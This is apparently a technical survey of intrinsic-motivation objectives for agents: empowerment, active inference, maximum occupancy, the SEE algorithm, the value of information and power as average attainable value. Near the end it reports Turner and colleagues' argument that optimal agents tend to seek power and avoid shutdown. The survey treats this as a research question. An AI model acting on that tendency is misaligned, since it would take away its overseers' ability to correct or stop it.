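I(π;o) = H(o) − ambiguity − information gain

The first part of Kiefer's conclusion still holds, because expected free energy and empowerment both penalise ambiguity. But information gain now has a minus sign, so for a given variety of outcomes, an agent increases its empowerment by making the results of its plans less informative about anything except the plans themselves.

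The table compares the quantities for an agent that has no preferences, sees states clearly and presses buttons at random. All values are in bits, and higher is better.

| Quantity | Cell | Hall | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Information gain plus plan entropy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mutual information minus risk (Friston and colleagues) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
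| Plan entropy minus outcome noise (Kiefer) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only empowerment ranks the hall first without a tie. Friston and colleagues' formula doesn't penalise noise, and Kiefer's doesn't account for the fact that all the buttons in the cell do the same thing.

### Assumptions that make the two agree

The two objectives agree if the agent has no preferences, is rewarded for plan entropy, is penalized for random results, sees states clearly, and has no two plans with the same result. The hall meets all the conditions that concern the world. In the hall, an agent that spreads its choices as evenly as possible also achieves the channel capacity.

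Kiefer argues that plan entropy belongs in active inference anyway, since an agent that infers which plan to follow should keep its beliefs about plans as spread out as its evidence allows. But plan entropy can work against empowerment once the agent has preferences. With the usual preference for outcome 1 at temperature 1, all four buttons in the cell have a G of 0.74 nats, while only one button in the hall does. An agent that chooses plans in proportion to exp(−G) therefore enters the cell 1.9 times as often as the hall. Friston and colleagues describe empowerment as avoiding situations with only one "escape route", but the cell's four buttons contribute to plan entropy as four separate routes even though they all lead to the same place.

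Expected free energy rewards randomness in states the agent sees clearly, so the penalty for random results has to come from elsewhere. Kiefer notes that the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent seeks as many future action and state paths as possible, can approximate empowerment if the designer gives the entropy of the next state a negative weight. With a weight of −1, the one-step objective is plan entropy minus outcome noise (the last row of the table), so it still ranks the cell as high as the hall.

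Clear observation matters because the mutual information in the appendix is between plans and states, while empowerment as originally defined counts only effects the agent can sense.

### Empowerment as a by-product

A weaker claim is that an agent that minimises free energy also tends to gain empowerment. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston and empowerment's co-inventor Polani, argue for this in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*. They built a small T-maze with three actions (left, right and cue). Going left or right leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability, and traps the agent there. The cue shows which side has the cheese. The agent plans one step ahead.

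| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit |
| After seeing the cue | 1.58 bits |
| Trapped on either side | 0 bits |

At the start, the agent predicts the same results for left and right, so it effectively has two options. The cue provides 1 bit of information and makes all three actions distinguishable. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a designer doesn't need to add empowerment as an explicit objective, because minimising free energy already leads the agent to form accurate beliefs and preserve its ability to form them.

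The maze shows only half of this. After reading the cue, the agent goes to the cheese and ends up in the trap with zero empowerment, whereas an agent driven by empowerment would have no reason to leave the cue. Information increases control here only because the cue reveals what the other two actions will do. Reading the sign in the sign room gives the agent the same 1 bit of information but no additional control.

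The increase in empowerment also depends on which observations count. Wilson and colleagues report that in the standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment starts at its maximum. They suggest computing both information gain and empowerment only over observations the agent has preferences about. This would stop an agent from exploring facts unrelated to its preferences, but it would also remove any reason to keep options open for preferences it doesn't yet have.

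They distinguish potential empowerment, which they measured, from actual empowerment, which counts only the actions an agent would choose given its preferences. In an example they credit to Polani, a footballer can send the ball to many places, but in front of an open goal has only one option worth taking. An agent that likes cheese has zero actual empowerment throughout the maze.

Agents with different objectives can also behave alike. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares active inference and empowerment as separate objectives in a world with two food sources. The empowerment agent and the deterministic version of the active inference agent both had concentrated policies, whereas an occupancy-maximising agent often switched between the food sources when it had plenty of energy. The paper attributes the active inference agent's settled behaviour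 to its preference for preserving energy and its attraction to reliable observations, so its similarity to the empowerment agent isn't evidence that it values control.

### Replacing expected free energy with empowerment

In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues examine which parts of active inference depend on one another. They separate four parts that are usually presented together: inference, the approximation that makes it practical, the objective, and the rule for choosing actions.

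In their reconstruction, the agent first uses its past observations and actions to compute a probability distribution over future observations, hidden states and model parameters for every possible sequence of future actions. An objective function then uses these predictions to score each sequence, and a selection rule chooses an action from the scores. Expected free energy is one possible objective, but the agent can use the same predictions to calculate empowerment, predictive information or knowledge seeking, which rewards learning about the world. A designer can therefore replace the objective without changing how the agent forms its beliefs.

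The inference can be exact or approximate. The agent can select actions with a standard rule from reinforcement learning or, as in active inference, infer them in the same optimisation that updates its beliefs. Biehl and colleagues found that the active inference version needs a step beyond changing the agent's model and approximating the result.

Their work undermines the idea that expected free energy is the only objective compatible with active inference. It also lets researchers compare motives more fairly, since two agents can have the same model and inference and differ only in what they pursue. But replacing expected free energy with empowerment removes the drive to learn that leads an agent to press the first button in the hall with unknown wiring. A designer who wants an agent to seek both learning and empowerment has to include both in the objective and set their relative weight.

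### Divergence minimisation as a common frame

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, derive both drives from one formula. Friston, Hafner and Parr are authors of both this paper and *Sophisticated Inference*. The agent minimises the divergence between the actual joint distribution of its observations *o* and some other variable *z*, and a target distribution T(o,z):

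D(p(o,z) ‖ T(o,z)) = average D(p(o|z) ‖ T(o)) − E[ln T(z|o) − ln p(z)]

The first term on the right measures how far the observations are from the preferred ones. The second is a lower bound on the mutual information between *z* and the observations, so minimising the divergence tends to increase it. The choice of *z* and of the target determines which drive results:

| Variable *z* | Does the target model its link to observations? | Resulting drive |
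|---|---|---|
| Actions | No | Varied action |
| Actions | Yes | Empowerment |
| Skills | Yes | Learning distinguishable skills |
| Hidden states | Yes | Information gain about states |
| Model parameters | Yes | Information gain about rules |

Neither empowerment nor information gain contains the other here, and an agent whose *z* includes both actions and parameters has both drives. Hafner and colleagues specify that the formula gives *realised* empowerment, the control an agent actually uses. The formula doesn't give the potential control that makes an agent stay where its options are open. The behaviour bonus in a weighted sum also gives realised empowerment.

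The cancellation found in the special-case argument also occurs here. If *z* is the action and the target predicts it from the observations as well as possible, the second term is the mutual information, and the first contains the same amount with the opposite sign. This leaves D(p(o)‖T(o)). With no preferences, minimising this means making observations as varied as possible, so the hall and the noisy room tie again. Hafner and colleagues present the result as a principled way to combine empowerment with a search for rare observations, but in these two rooms that search cancels the advantage that control gives the hall.

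The framework is useful for classifying objectives and designing new ones, but it provides little support for the claim that active inference contains empowerment. Hafner and colleagues report no experiments, and they say the framework can describe any system if the target is unrestricted, since one can always choose the system's actual behaviour as the target. They also note that a suitable target recovers expected free energy, which makes expected free energy another special case of the framework.

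Active inference can arguably accommodate empowerment, since an agent whose objective is empowerment can use its inference methods, and a modified free energy rewards control under the conditions above. But minimising ordinary expected free energy does not by itself make an agent seek control. When the agent prefers outcome 1, the cell and the hall have the same expected free energy, although the hall provides 2 bits of empowerment and the cell none. A designer who wants that difference to matter has to add empowerment to the objective and decide how much weight to give it.

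## Goal-like behaviour in agents given no preferred outcome

An agent with no preference for food may still look for it, because it can't do anything else if it starves. If a drive for options produced enough such behaviour on its own, a designer wouldn't need to add preferred outcomes. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) argues that much apparently goal-directed behaviour arises this way. Its maximum occupancy principle proposes that agents seek to visit as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and safety matter only because they let the agent keep moving.

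The idea has a forerunner in physics, the "causal entropic forces" that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013. These forces push a system towards states from which more future paths are open. Kiefer notes that they are closely related to a form of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that systems driven by either tend to settle near an unstable state, such as a pole balanced upright, and then do little.

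### The maximum occupancy principle

The agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [ α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ]

The first entropy is the variety of the agent's own actions in state *s*. The second is the randomness of the next state once the agent has chosen an action. Here α and β are the weights on these two entropies, and γ is the usual discount. The best policy is

π(a|s) ∝ exp( (β/α) H(S′|s,a) + (γ/α) E[V(s′)] )

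where V(s′) is the value of the state the agent reaches next. Only the ratio β/α affects this policy, because doubling both weights also doubles every value.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the use of entropy from a few assumptions. The gain from a step depends only on its probability, is larger for less probable steps, and changes smoothly with probability. The expected gain of a two-step path must equal the sum of the expected gains of its steps. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the gain has to turn products into sums. Only a multiple of −ln p does that, and the average of −ln p is entropy.

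In this derivation, *p* is the probability of the action multiplied by the probability of the state that follows, so the derivation supports equal weights on action entropy and state entropy. Most of the simulations instead use α = 1 and β = 0, which rewards only varied actions. This change has no effect in a world without randomness, where the entropy of the state that follows an action is always zero, but it matters in a random world.

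In a single round with β = 0, all four rooms score 2 bits because each has four buttons. With β = 1, the noisy room scores highest, at 4 bits. Like other bonuses for varied action, both versions give the hall and the cell the same score, so any goal-like behaviour has to come from the later steps.

### Why the agent eats and avoids danger

Suppose a living agent always has four actions with predictable results, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it can live forever, its value is ln 4 / (1 − 0.99), or 139 nats. Death leaves it with only one action, staying dead, so its value is then 0. If the agent is about to starve and only one move reaches food, it makes that move almost every time. When it has plenty of energy, a move away from food lowers its value only slightly, so it moves nearly at random.

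The agent does not try to live as long as possible. If one of its four actions carries a 1% chance of death, the agent still takes that action 9% of the time, a little under a third as often as each safe action. It lives for about 1,080 steps on average, although it could live forever by never taking the risk. An agent that was rewarded for each step of life and always chose its best action would never take the risk.

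Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds against an agent rewarded for staying alive. To give the two agents similar lifetimes, they made the rewarded agent choose at random on 45% of its steps in the first world below and 6% in the second. On the cart, they compared the agents with and without this added randomness.

| World | Occupancy agent | Agent rewarded for survival |
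|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with food in each | Visits all the rooms, and heads straight for food when low on energy | Stays mostly near one food source |
| Mouse, cat and one food source | Lures the cat around an obstacle, about equally often in each direction | Circles clockwise up to 90% of the time |
| Pole on a moving cart | Swings the pole from side to side | Keeps the pole nearly upright |
| Four-legged robot | Makes long trips at varied speeds | Stays closer to the start and often barely moves |

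The mouse's behaviour looks the most planned. It draws the cat to one side of the obstacle and then runs around to the food. Its objective has no term for food or cats, but in its model of the world, it dies without food and the cat can kill it.

The comparison agent differs less from the occupancy agent than it seems. When a living agent has *n* actions, its action entropy equals ln *n* minus the divergence of its policy from uniform random choice. On the cart, every living state offers the same five actions, so the occupancy objective is exactly a reward of ln 5 for each step alive, minus a penalty for acting less randomly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent given only the penalty becomes a random walker that takes no account of death. The occupancy objective therefore already includes a survival reward, and the experiments mainly show the benefit of acting randomly when it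 is safe instead of on a fixed share of steps.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also varied β in a few worlds. When every move in one of the four rooms had a random result, agents with a higher β spent more time there, but agents with a longer horizon spent less, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. In another world, the agent could open a fence for a pet that moved at random. The fence was open about half the time at β = 0 and almost always at β = 1. They call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would do the same for anything whose random movement the fence restricted, so the result doesn't show concern for the pet.

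### Comparison with empowerment and active inference

In the four rooms, an agent maximising five-step empowerment alternated between the middle of a room and a food source. On the cart, an empowered agent kept the pole near upright, where small pushes have the most varied effects. An active inference agent with an equal preference for all living states also behaved much less variably than the occupancy agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that its best policy is deterministic except when plans are equally good, and that, with discounting and no randomness in the world, the agent is equivalent to one rewarded for each step alive.

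Kiefer raises three objections to these comparisons. First, the agents could see the whole state, so the ambiguity term in expected free energy had no effect. Second, the default of β = 0 left out half of the occupancy objective. Third, the plan entropy that Kiefer includes in active inference would make its behaviour less deterministic. The second objection has little force in the four rooms and on the cart, because their standard versions contain no randomness. It matters more for the mouse, since the cat's moves are partly random.

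*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, a 2026 paper by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, addresses the first and third objections. It uses a 5 × 5 grid world with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and an agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The researchers can adjust how randomly the active inference agent chooses its actions.

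At a setting where both agents lived about equally long, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8. The occupancy agent spent 26% of its time standing on a source, and the active inference agent spent 41%. Making the active inference agent less random raised its average lifespan from 539 steps to 4,883, but it stopped visiting the second source. No setting gave the active inference agent both the long life and the wide movement of the occupancy agent.

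The difference in behaviour depends partly on this world, where only the food sources offer reliable observations. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the active inference agent to explore more widely where many things in many places are uncertain. They also gave the empowerment agent a horizon of only five steps, too short to reach one source from the other.

### Why the agent avoids death

Kiefer's main objection concerns death, which the simulations represent as a state that never varies and that the agent can never leave.

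1. An occupancy agent stays alive only because it expects more variety from living than from dying.
2. In the simulations this is true by construction, because death has zero entropy for the rest of time.
3. Physically, death is the breakdown of the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Its matter disperses into a state of higher entropy, although the organism no longer causes any of that variety.
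4. An agent that values entropy from any source should therefore find death attractive.
5. It avoids death only if its objective separates the variety it produces itself from the variety of the world. The division into actions and states does this, and so assumes from the start an agent that must continue to exist.

Whether the fourth step holds depends on β. If a dead body moves at random among 1,000 equally likely arrangements at every step, it has ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of state entropy. A living agent with four actions and predictable results has ln 4, or 1.4 nats, of action entropy. The agent would then prefer death to life whenever β/α exceeds 0.2, which includes the equal weights that the derivation supports.

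At β = 0 the agent ignores the dispersal, so this part of the objection fails. The fifth step still applies, because the result depends entirely on the list of actions available to a dead agent. If a robot's motors have burnt out but its software can still issue four commands, a model could reasonably include all four as actions. The broken robot then scores as highly as a working one, just as the cell scores as highly as the hall, so the objective gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking.

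The original model assumes, reasonably, that a dead animal has no actions. The agent's survival behaviour therefore depends on this assumption as well as on seeking variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Kiefer concludes that active inference and maximum occupancy differ mainly in whether the requirement to survive is explicit.

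Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept this conclusion. They agree that an equivalent of the survival preference arises from how the model treats terminal states, but argue that their approach still needs no tuned preferences. They keep β = 0 and a value of zero for death in their simulations, so the simulations don't test the physical objection.

The paper's appendix shows that the active inference agent's behaviour depends heavily on the penalty for dying. The agent's preference distribution gives zero energy a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of 1,382. With that penalty, the agent lived much longer but behaved almost deterministically whenever its energy was low. With no penalty, agents with fairly random policies valued near-starvation above being full. The main comparison used a penalty of 100, which implies a probability of 0.37 for zero energy. The occupancy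 agent also has a penalty for dying, though it is less visible. At β = 0, no state can have a value below zero, while a living state can be worth up to 161 nats with five actions and the same discount of 0.99.

Empowerment avoids both versions of the problem. Commands to a broken motor have no distinguishable effects, and random dispersal is noise, so neither increases empowerment. An agent driven to seek control therefore has a better reason to survive than one driven to seek variety.

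### An algorithm for maximising empowerment at scale

Researchers had long predicted that empowered agents would survive, gather resources and reshape their surroundings, but had mostly shown this in small worlds. Ji and colleagues built an algorithm called SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment) to test the prediction in larger ones. SEE uses effective empowerment, the information that the agent's current skills convey, as a lower bound on the potential empowerment of a state. If the agent has eight equally likely skills and an observer can always tell from the result which one it used, the bound is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

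SEE trains two policies together:

1. The skill policy takes a randomly chosen skill *z* and acts it out from a starting state s₀.
2. A classifier learns to guess *z* from s₀ and a later state s₊. The skill policy earns more reward when the classifier recognises the skill more confidently, so different skills come to have different results.
3. The average of log₂( q(z|s₀,s₊) / p(z) ) estimates the empowerment of s₀. Here *q* is the probability the classifier gives to the skill, and *p* is the probability of choosing it.
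4. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward in every state it visits, so it learns to go where many skills are available.

An imperfect classifier can only lower the average in the third step, so the estimate remains a lower bound.

In each episode, the second policy runs for 100 steps, then a random skill takes over from wherever the agent is. This lets the agent practise its skills in places the second policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, the second often failed to reach good positions. The agent's estimated empowerment rose during the first part of an episode and fell once a skill began, which they describe as gathering power and then spending it.

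SEE reaches states with high empowerment and then uses that empowerment, which an agent that only maximises potential empowerment would never do. But the switch happens at a fixed time and the skill is random, so the agent doesn't use its options to bring about any particular outcome.

### Tools, shelters and survival in Crafter

The most ambitious test was Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. The agent received no reward for achievements, but after a billion training steps it unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 per episode. The best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards unlocked about 5.5. In one episode, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that same point, it used different skills to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

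The agent also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the loss of control that comes with death. An agent they trained only to stay alive learned to survive but not to make complex tools, so survival alone does not explain the first agent's toolmaking.

The achievement count is an imperfect measure of empowerment. A version of SEE without the correction that makes its estimate a valid lower bound unlocked more than nine achievements. Another version, with a different classifier, scored well on achievements, but its empowerment estimate collapsed.

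Early in training, the agent also surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues interpret this as building a house for defence. Their pictures come from selected episodes in all five training runs, so the behaviour wasn't a single accident, but the pictures don't show how often it occurred. The agent may instead have placed these objects because doing so uses up materials, and the classifier recognised skills by changes in materials. An agent that stands still and places objects in every direction will end up enclosed whether or not it needs shelter.

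### Controlling a ball and blocks

SEE also learned sensible behaviour with simulated bodies. A four-legged "ant" walked to a ball, then used its skills to kick it in different directions. A robot gripper moved behind three blocks and stayed there until it used a skill to knock them away. Two earlier methods for maximising empowerment mostly failed on these tasks. With one of those methods, the ant sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where it is harder to control.

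The comparison somewhat favours SEE, because neither of the earlier methods had complete public code and Ji and colleagues had to write their own versions. The earlier methods also measure empowerment over fixed sequences of actions, while SEE's skills can react to what happens.

These tasks also show that empowerment is sensitive to how it is measured. In continuous worlds, a flexible classifier can distinguish skills by tiny differences in position, so skills that hardly do anything score highly. Ji and colleagues added noise to the classifier's input states, so that a skill had to produce a larger difference to count. They also used a classifier that favours sustained movement in one direction through its learned features. With a more flexible classifier, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for SEE, and the ant's skills barely moved it.

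### Whether the choice of variables is a hidden preference

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured the agent's control over only the 12 quantities in its inventory, so that it would not seek control over its own health or hunger. The policies still received health and hunger as inputs, so the restriction reflects what the designers wanted rather than a limit on what the agent could observe. Spending wood and losing health are both ways for the agent to reach a distinguishable state, but only the change in wood counted towards the measure.

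Seeking control over its inventory also gives the agent an advantage in the comparison with earlier curiosity methods that treat every part of the observation alike. Of Crafter's 22 achievements, 12 consist of obtaining an item or tool, and four more involve placing something using materials from the inventory. The agent's objective therefore directs it towards what most of the achievements require.

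The designers' choice of which variables empowerment covered also affected the ant's behaviour. When empowerment covered all 42 variables of the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and its skills spread out from there. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball. The ant also started much closer to the ball in this second case, but only then did its skills include kicking and dribbling the ball.

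Group behaviour can be just as sensitive to the choice of variables. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated a flock of 125 agents, each seeking control over its own heading. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, because an agent in a fully aligned flock has little control over its heading. Charlesworth and Turner had earlier simulated agents that kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible, and these formed a single aligned flock. The two models also differ in other ways, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of variables, but Shah and colleagues list it among the things that determine a group's behaviour.

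The maximum occupancy principle has a similar hidden choice in its list of actions. Giving a dead agent one action instead of four makes survival valuable, even though the designer never specified a preference for survival.

Choosing which variables count still specifies less than an ordinary preference does, because it doesn't make one value of a variable better than another. The agent in Crafter gathers wood because the game gives it more choices when it has wood, which it can keep or spend. If the environment doesn't favour one value in this way, the choice of variables won't either. Suppose the designer of the hall counts only whether outcome 1 occurs. The hall's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, and the agent can bring about either of the two results that count, but it still has no reason to press button 1 rather than another button.

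## Whether an agent with fixed goals needs a separate term for options or information

A preference for certain outcomes can give an agent reasons to seek information and options. An agent that needs to find a particular door has a reason to read the sign that points to it. If its goal might change, it also has a reason to stay where it can pursue several goals. A separate bonus for information or empowerment could therefore be redundant for an agent that plans well.

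### The redundancy argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's utility function covers everything the designer wants, so knowledge and options matter only for the outcomes they make possible.
2. The agent's model gives every possibility the right probability.
3. The agent plans to the end of the task and allows for how later observations will change its beliefs and choices.

If all three hold, a plan's expected utility already includes the benefit of whatever the agent will learn and whatever choices it will still have. Adding a bonus for either counts that benefit twice, so the agent may choose a plan with lower expected utility.

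For information, the argument relies on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good proved it within Leonard Savage's decision theory, and that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it around 1930. For acts *a*, observations *o* and utility *u*, it says

average over o of [ max over a of E(u|a,o) ] ≥ max over a of E(u|a)

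On the left the agent observes before it chooses, and on the right it chooses without observing. An agent that observes first can still take the act it would have taken without observing, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better if some possible observation would change its choice. The theorem assumes that observing is free and doesn't affect which act will succeed.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, at even odds, and the agent may open only one. Guessing has an expected utility of 0.5. If a sign shows the right door, reading it first raises the expected utility to 1, so an agent that satisfies the three premises will pay up to 0.5 to read it, without any drive for information. If the agent also gets a bonus of 0.2 per bit, it will pay up to 0.7, because the sign provides one bit. At a price of 0.6, it reads the sign and ends up with 0.4, less than the 0.5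 it could expect from guessing.

A better choice of weight can't generally fix this, because the value of a sign isn't proportional to the information in it:

| Sign | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, and the sign is always right | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Even odds, and the sign is right 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.3 |
| Agent is already 90% sure, and the sign is right 80% of the time | 0.10 bits | 0 |
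| Sign settles an unrelated fact | 1 bit | 0 |

In the third row, the agent would open the same door whatever the sign showed. The value per bit is 0.5 in the first row, about 1.1 in the second and zero in the other two.

The same reasoning applies to options. Suppose the agent must pick the cell or the hall before it learns its final goal. With probability *p*, the goal changes from outcome 1 to one of the four outcomes at random. The hall is worth 1 either way, because the agent can press whichever button it needs. The cell is worth 1 − 0.75*p*. The agent should therefore give up as much as 0.75*p* of reward to choose the hall. If choosing the hall means giving up 0.4, it is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.53. A weight of 0.375*p* per bit of empowerment would give the same answer, and this weight is zero when the goal is certain to stay the same. But the designer would have to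 know *p* to set the weight, and an agent that knows *p* can compare the expected values of the cell and the hall without it.

This calculation counts success at whatever goal the agent ends up with. If the utility function rewards only outcome 1, the agent has no reason to prepare for a different goal, even if one is likely.

### Planners that ignore what they will learn

The third premise is usually false, because planning over future beliefs takes too much computation in most tasks. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) analyses intrinsic rewards as a way to make up for this. It describes learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, in which a state combines the agent's physical situation *s* with everything it has experienced so far, *h*. A policy for this process is a complete learning algorithm, and the optimal policy explores exactly as much as is needed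 to maximise expected return.

In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 at every step it eats there. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Crossing between them subtracts 5 from the reward, and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Stay on the weed | 420 |
| Go to the bush and stay there | 280 |
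| Try the bush, and come back if it is empty | 600 |

The third plan is best, but many learning algorithms don't evaluate it. They compare fixed policies as if their current beliefs would never change, so they value staying on the weed at 420 and moving to the bush at 280, and the caterpillar stays. A bonus for what the caterpillar would learn at the bush could correct this. But at a discount factor of 0.8, staying is worth 105 and trying the bush 100.5, so a bonus that sent the caterpillar across would lower its expected return.

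Lidayan and colleagues split the best achievable value of a situation into two parts:

V(s,h) = [ V(s,h) − V(s,h₀) ] + V(s,h₀)

Here h₀ is the agent's experience at the start. The bracketed expression is the value of information, the change in expected return due to what the agent has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Prediction-error bonuses and information gain are rough signals of the value of information, and a reward for getting closer to a visible goal is a signal of the value of opportunity.

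Information can have negative value under this definition. If the caterpillar learns, while still on the weed, that the bush is empty, its expected return falls from 600 to 420. If it learns that the bush has food, it rises to 2,845. The average change is a gain of 62.5, which agrees with Good's theorem. Information gain is a poor substitute for these figures because it depends only on how much the agent's beliefs change.

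Some agents learn to explore without an exploration bonus. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only to maximise reward on many related tasks, including slot-machine problems and grid worlds. They expected exploration to emerge under three conditions: the tasks share a structure that makes past experience useful, the agent remembers that experience, and training gives early actions credit for rewards that come much later. The agents learned to seek information when the first two conditions held. The third wasn't always necessary, which Rentschler and Roberts attribute to an effect resembling Thompson sampling, a method that explores by acting on a randomly drawn guess about the world. These results support the redundancy argument for agents that have practised on similar problems, but not for agents facing an unfamiliar one.

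### Wrong models and vague beliefs

A false model violates the second premise, but adding a bonus for options or information doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent is wrongly certain that the prize is behind the left door. It calculates both the sign's value and its expected information gain from that belief, so both are zero. Empowerment can fail in the same way, as it did for the agent that didn't know how the hall's buttons were wired. A bonus for visiting rarely visited places could get either agent to investigate, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

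An agent may also not have exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such beliefs, so these agents might rationally avoid free evidence. A bonus for information would push them towards looking at it, but the argument that the bonus is redundant can't establish whether they should look, because it relies on Good's theorem.

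The best reward for a limited agent may differ from what its designer wants. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the agent's reward as something to optimise for the designer's benefit, and argue that well-chosen internal rewards can compensate for the agent's limitations. On this view, a bonus for options or information corrects for a particular weakness in the agent and should shrink as the agent improves.

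### Power as average attainable value

If the designer doesn't know which goals the agent will have later, one way to measure its options is to average how well it could do over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state *s* this way:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the return the agent would get from *s* if it acted optimally for the reward function R. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

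Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent stays with the outcome it reaches. An agent that can choose among *n* outcomes then has a power of n/(n + 1), the expected value of the highest of *n* draws.

| Situation | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Noisy room | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Hall | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| Dial with 1,024 positions | 10 bits | 0.999 |

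The hall scores higher than the noisy room on both measures, because an agent gains nothing from variety it can't control. Extra options raise power less than empowerment. The dial has five times the hall's empowerment but only about 1.25 times its power, since most of the extra positions hardly improve on the best of the first few. If none of the possible goals concerned the dial's position, its 1,024 settings would add nothing to power. The designer therefore has to specify a distribution over goals to measure power, whereas measuring empowerment requires a choice of variables.

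The redundancy argument also applies to power. Power is the average reward per step that an optimal planner would expect if its goal were drawn at random and revealed when it reached a position. Such a planner would value powerful positions without a separate term for power.

Turner and colleagues raise two other objections to empowerment. First, it needs an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment alternates between odd and even horizons, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. Second, the usual definition counts only the final state. They compare two states with equal empowerment at every horizon. From one, the agent can choose an early reward and a later reward independently, while from the other its early choice restricts the later one. They acknowledge that a version based on whole paths might fix this, and closed-loop empowerment is such a version.

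One weakness of power is that it assumes the agent can find the optimal policy for every goal. By that standard, anyone who can choose lottery numbers has the power to win, even without knowing which numbers will win. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, the agent can reach three of five final states easily, but each of the other two requires one specific action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the agent's power at the start is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach the three easy states, and 0.83 only if it discovers the two rare actions.

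### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

The main result of Turner and colleagues concerns agents with no drive for power. Suppose an agent must choose between a room that leads to one outcome and a room where it can pick any of three others, and it will keep the outcome it gets. If a reward function gives one outcome a higher reward than the rest, three quarters of the ways to reassign its rewards among the four outcomes put the highest reward in the room with three outcomes. Most goals therefore make that room the better choice.

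Turner and colleagues prove that at least half of the reassignments favour keeping options open under certain conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three quarters for a case like the one above. The conditions are:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it acts optimally.
- After relabelling some states, everything the agent could do after the less flexible choice has a copy among the things it could do after the more flexible one.
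- If the agent discounts rewards, the copy has to include the whole path and its timing. If it cares only about average reward in the long run, it is enough to compare the states or cycles where it could end up.

Turner and colleagues infer from the long-run version that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single final state, while staying active usually leaves many reachable. However, they count all reassignments equally, whereas a designer doesn't choose a reward function at random. They present the result as a reason to take power-seeking by AI systems seriously, not as proof that it will occur.

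The tendency is weaker than a drive for power would be. In another example, a detour leads to a state from which the agent can reach any of three final states, while a more direct route leads to only two of them. With uniform rewards, the state on the detour has a power of 0.75 and the state on the direct route 0.67. Yet the direct route is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the best final state is usually one of the two it leads to. An agent with a large enough bonus for power would take the detour every time.

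### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer may want a bonus that helps the agent learn without changing what it finally does. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this is possible if the designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and pays the agent only for changes in it. Lidayan and colleagues extend the idea to potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced. If φ(h) is the potential after experience *h*, the bonus at each step is

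γφ(h after) − φ(h before)

In the discounted sum of these bonuses, every potential except the first cancels out. The total is −φ(h₀) whatever the agent does, so the bonuses can't change which way of learning is best. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that for any bonus without this form, there is a problem in which it changes the optimal behaviour.

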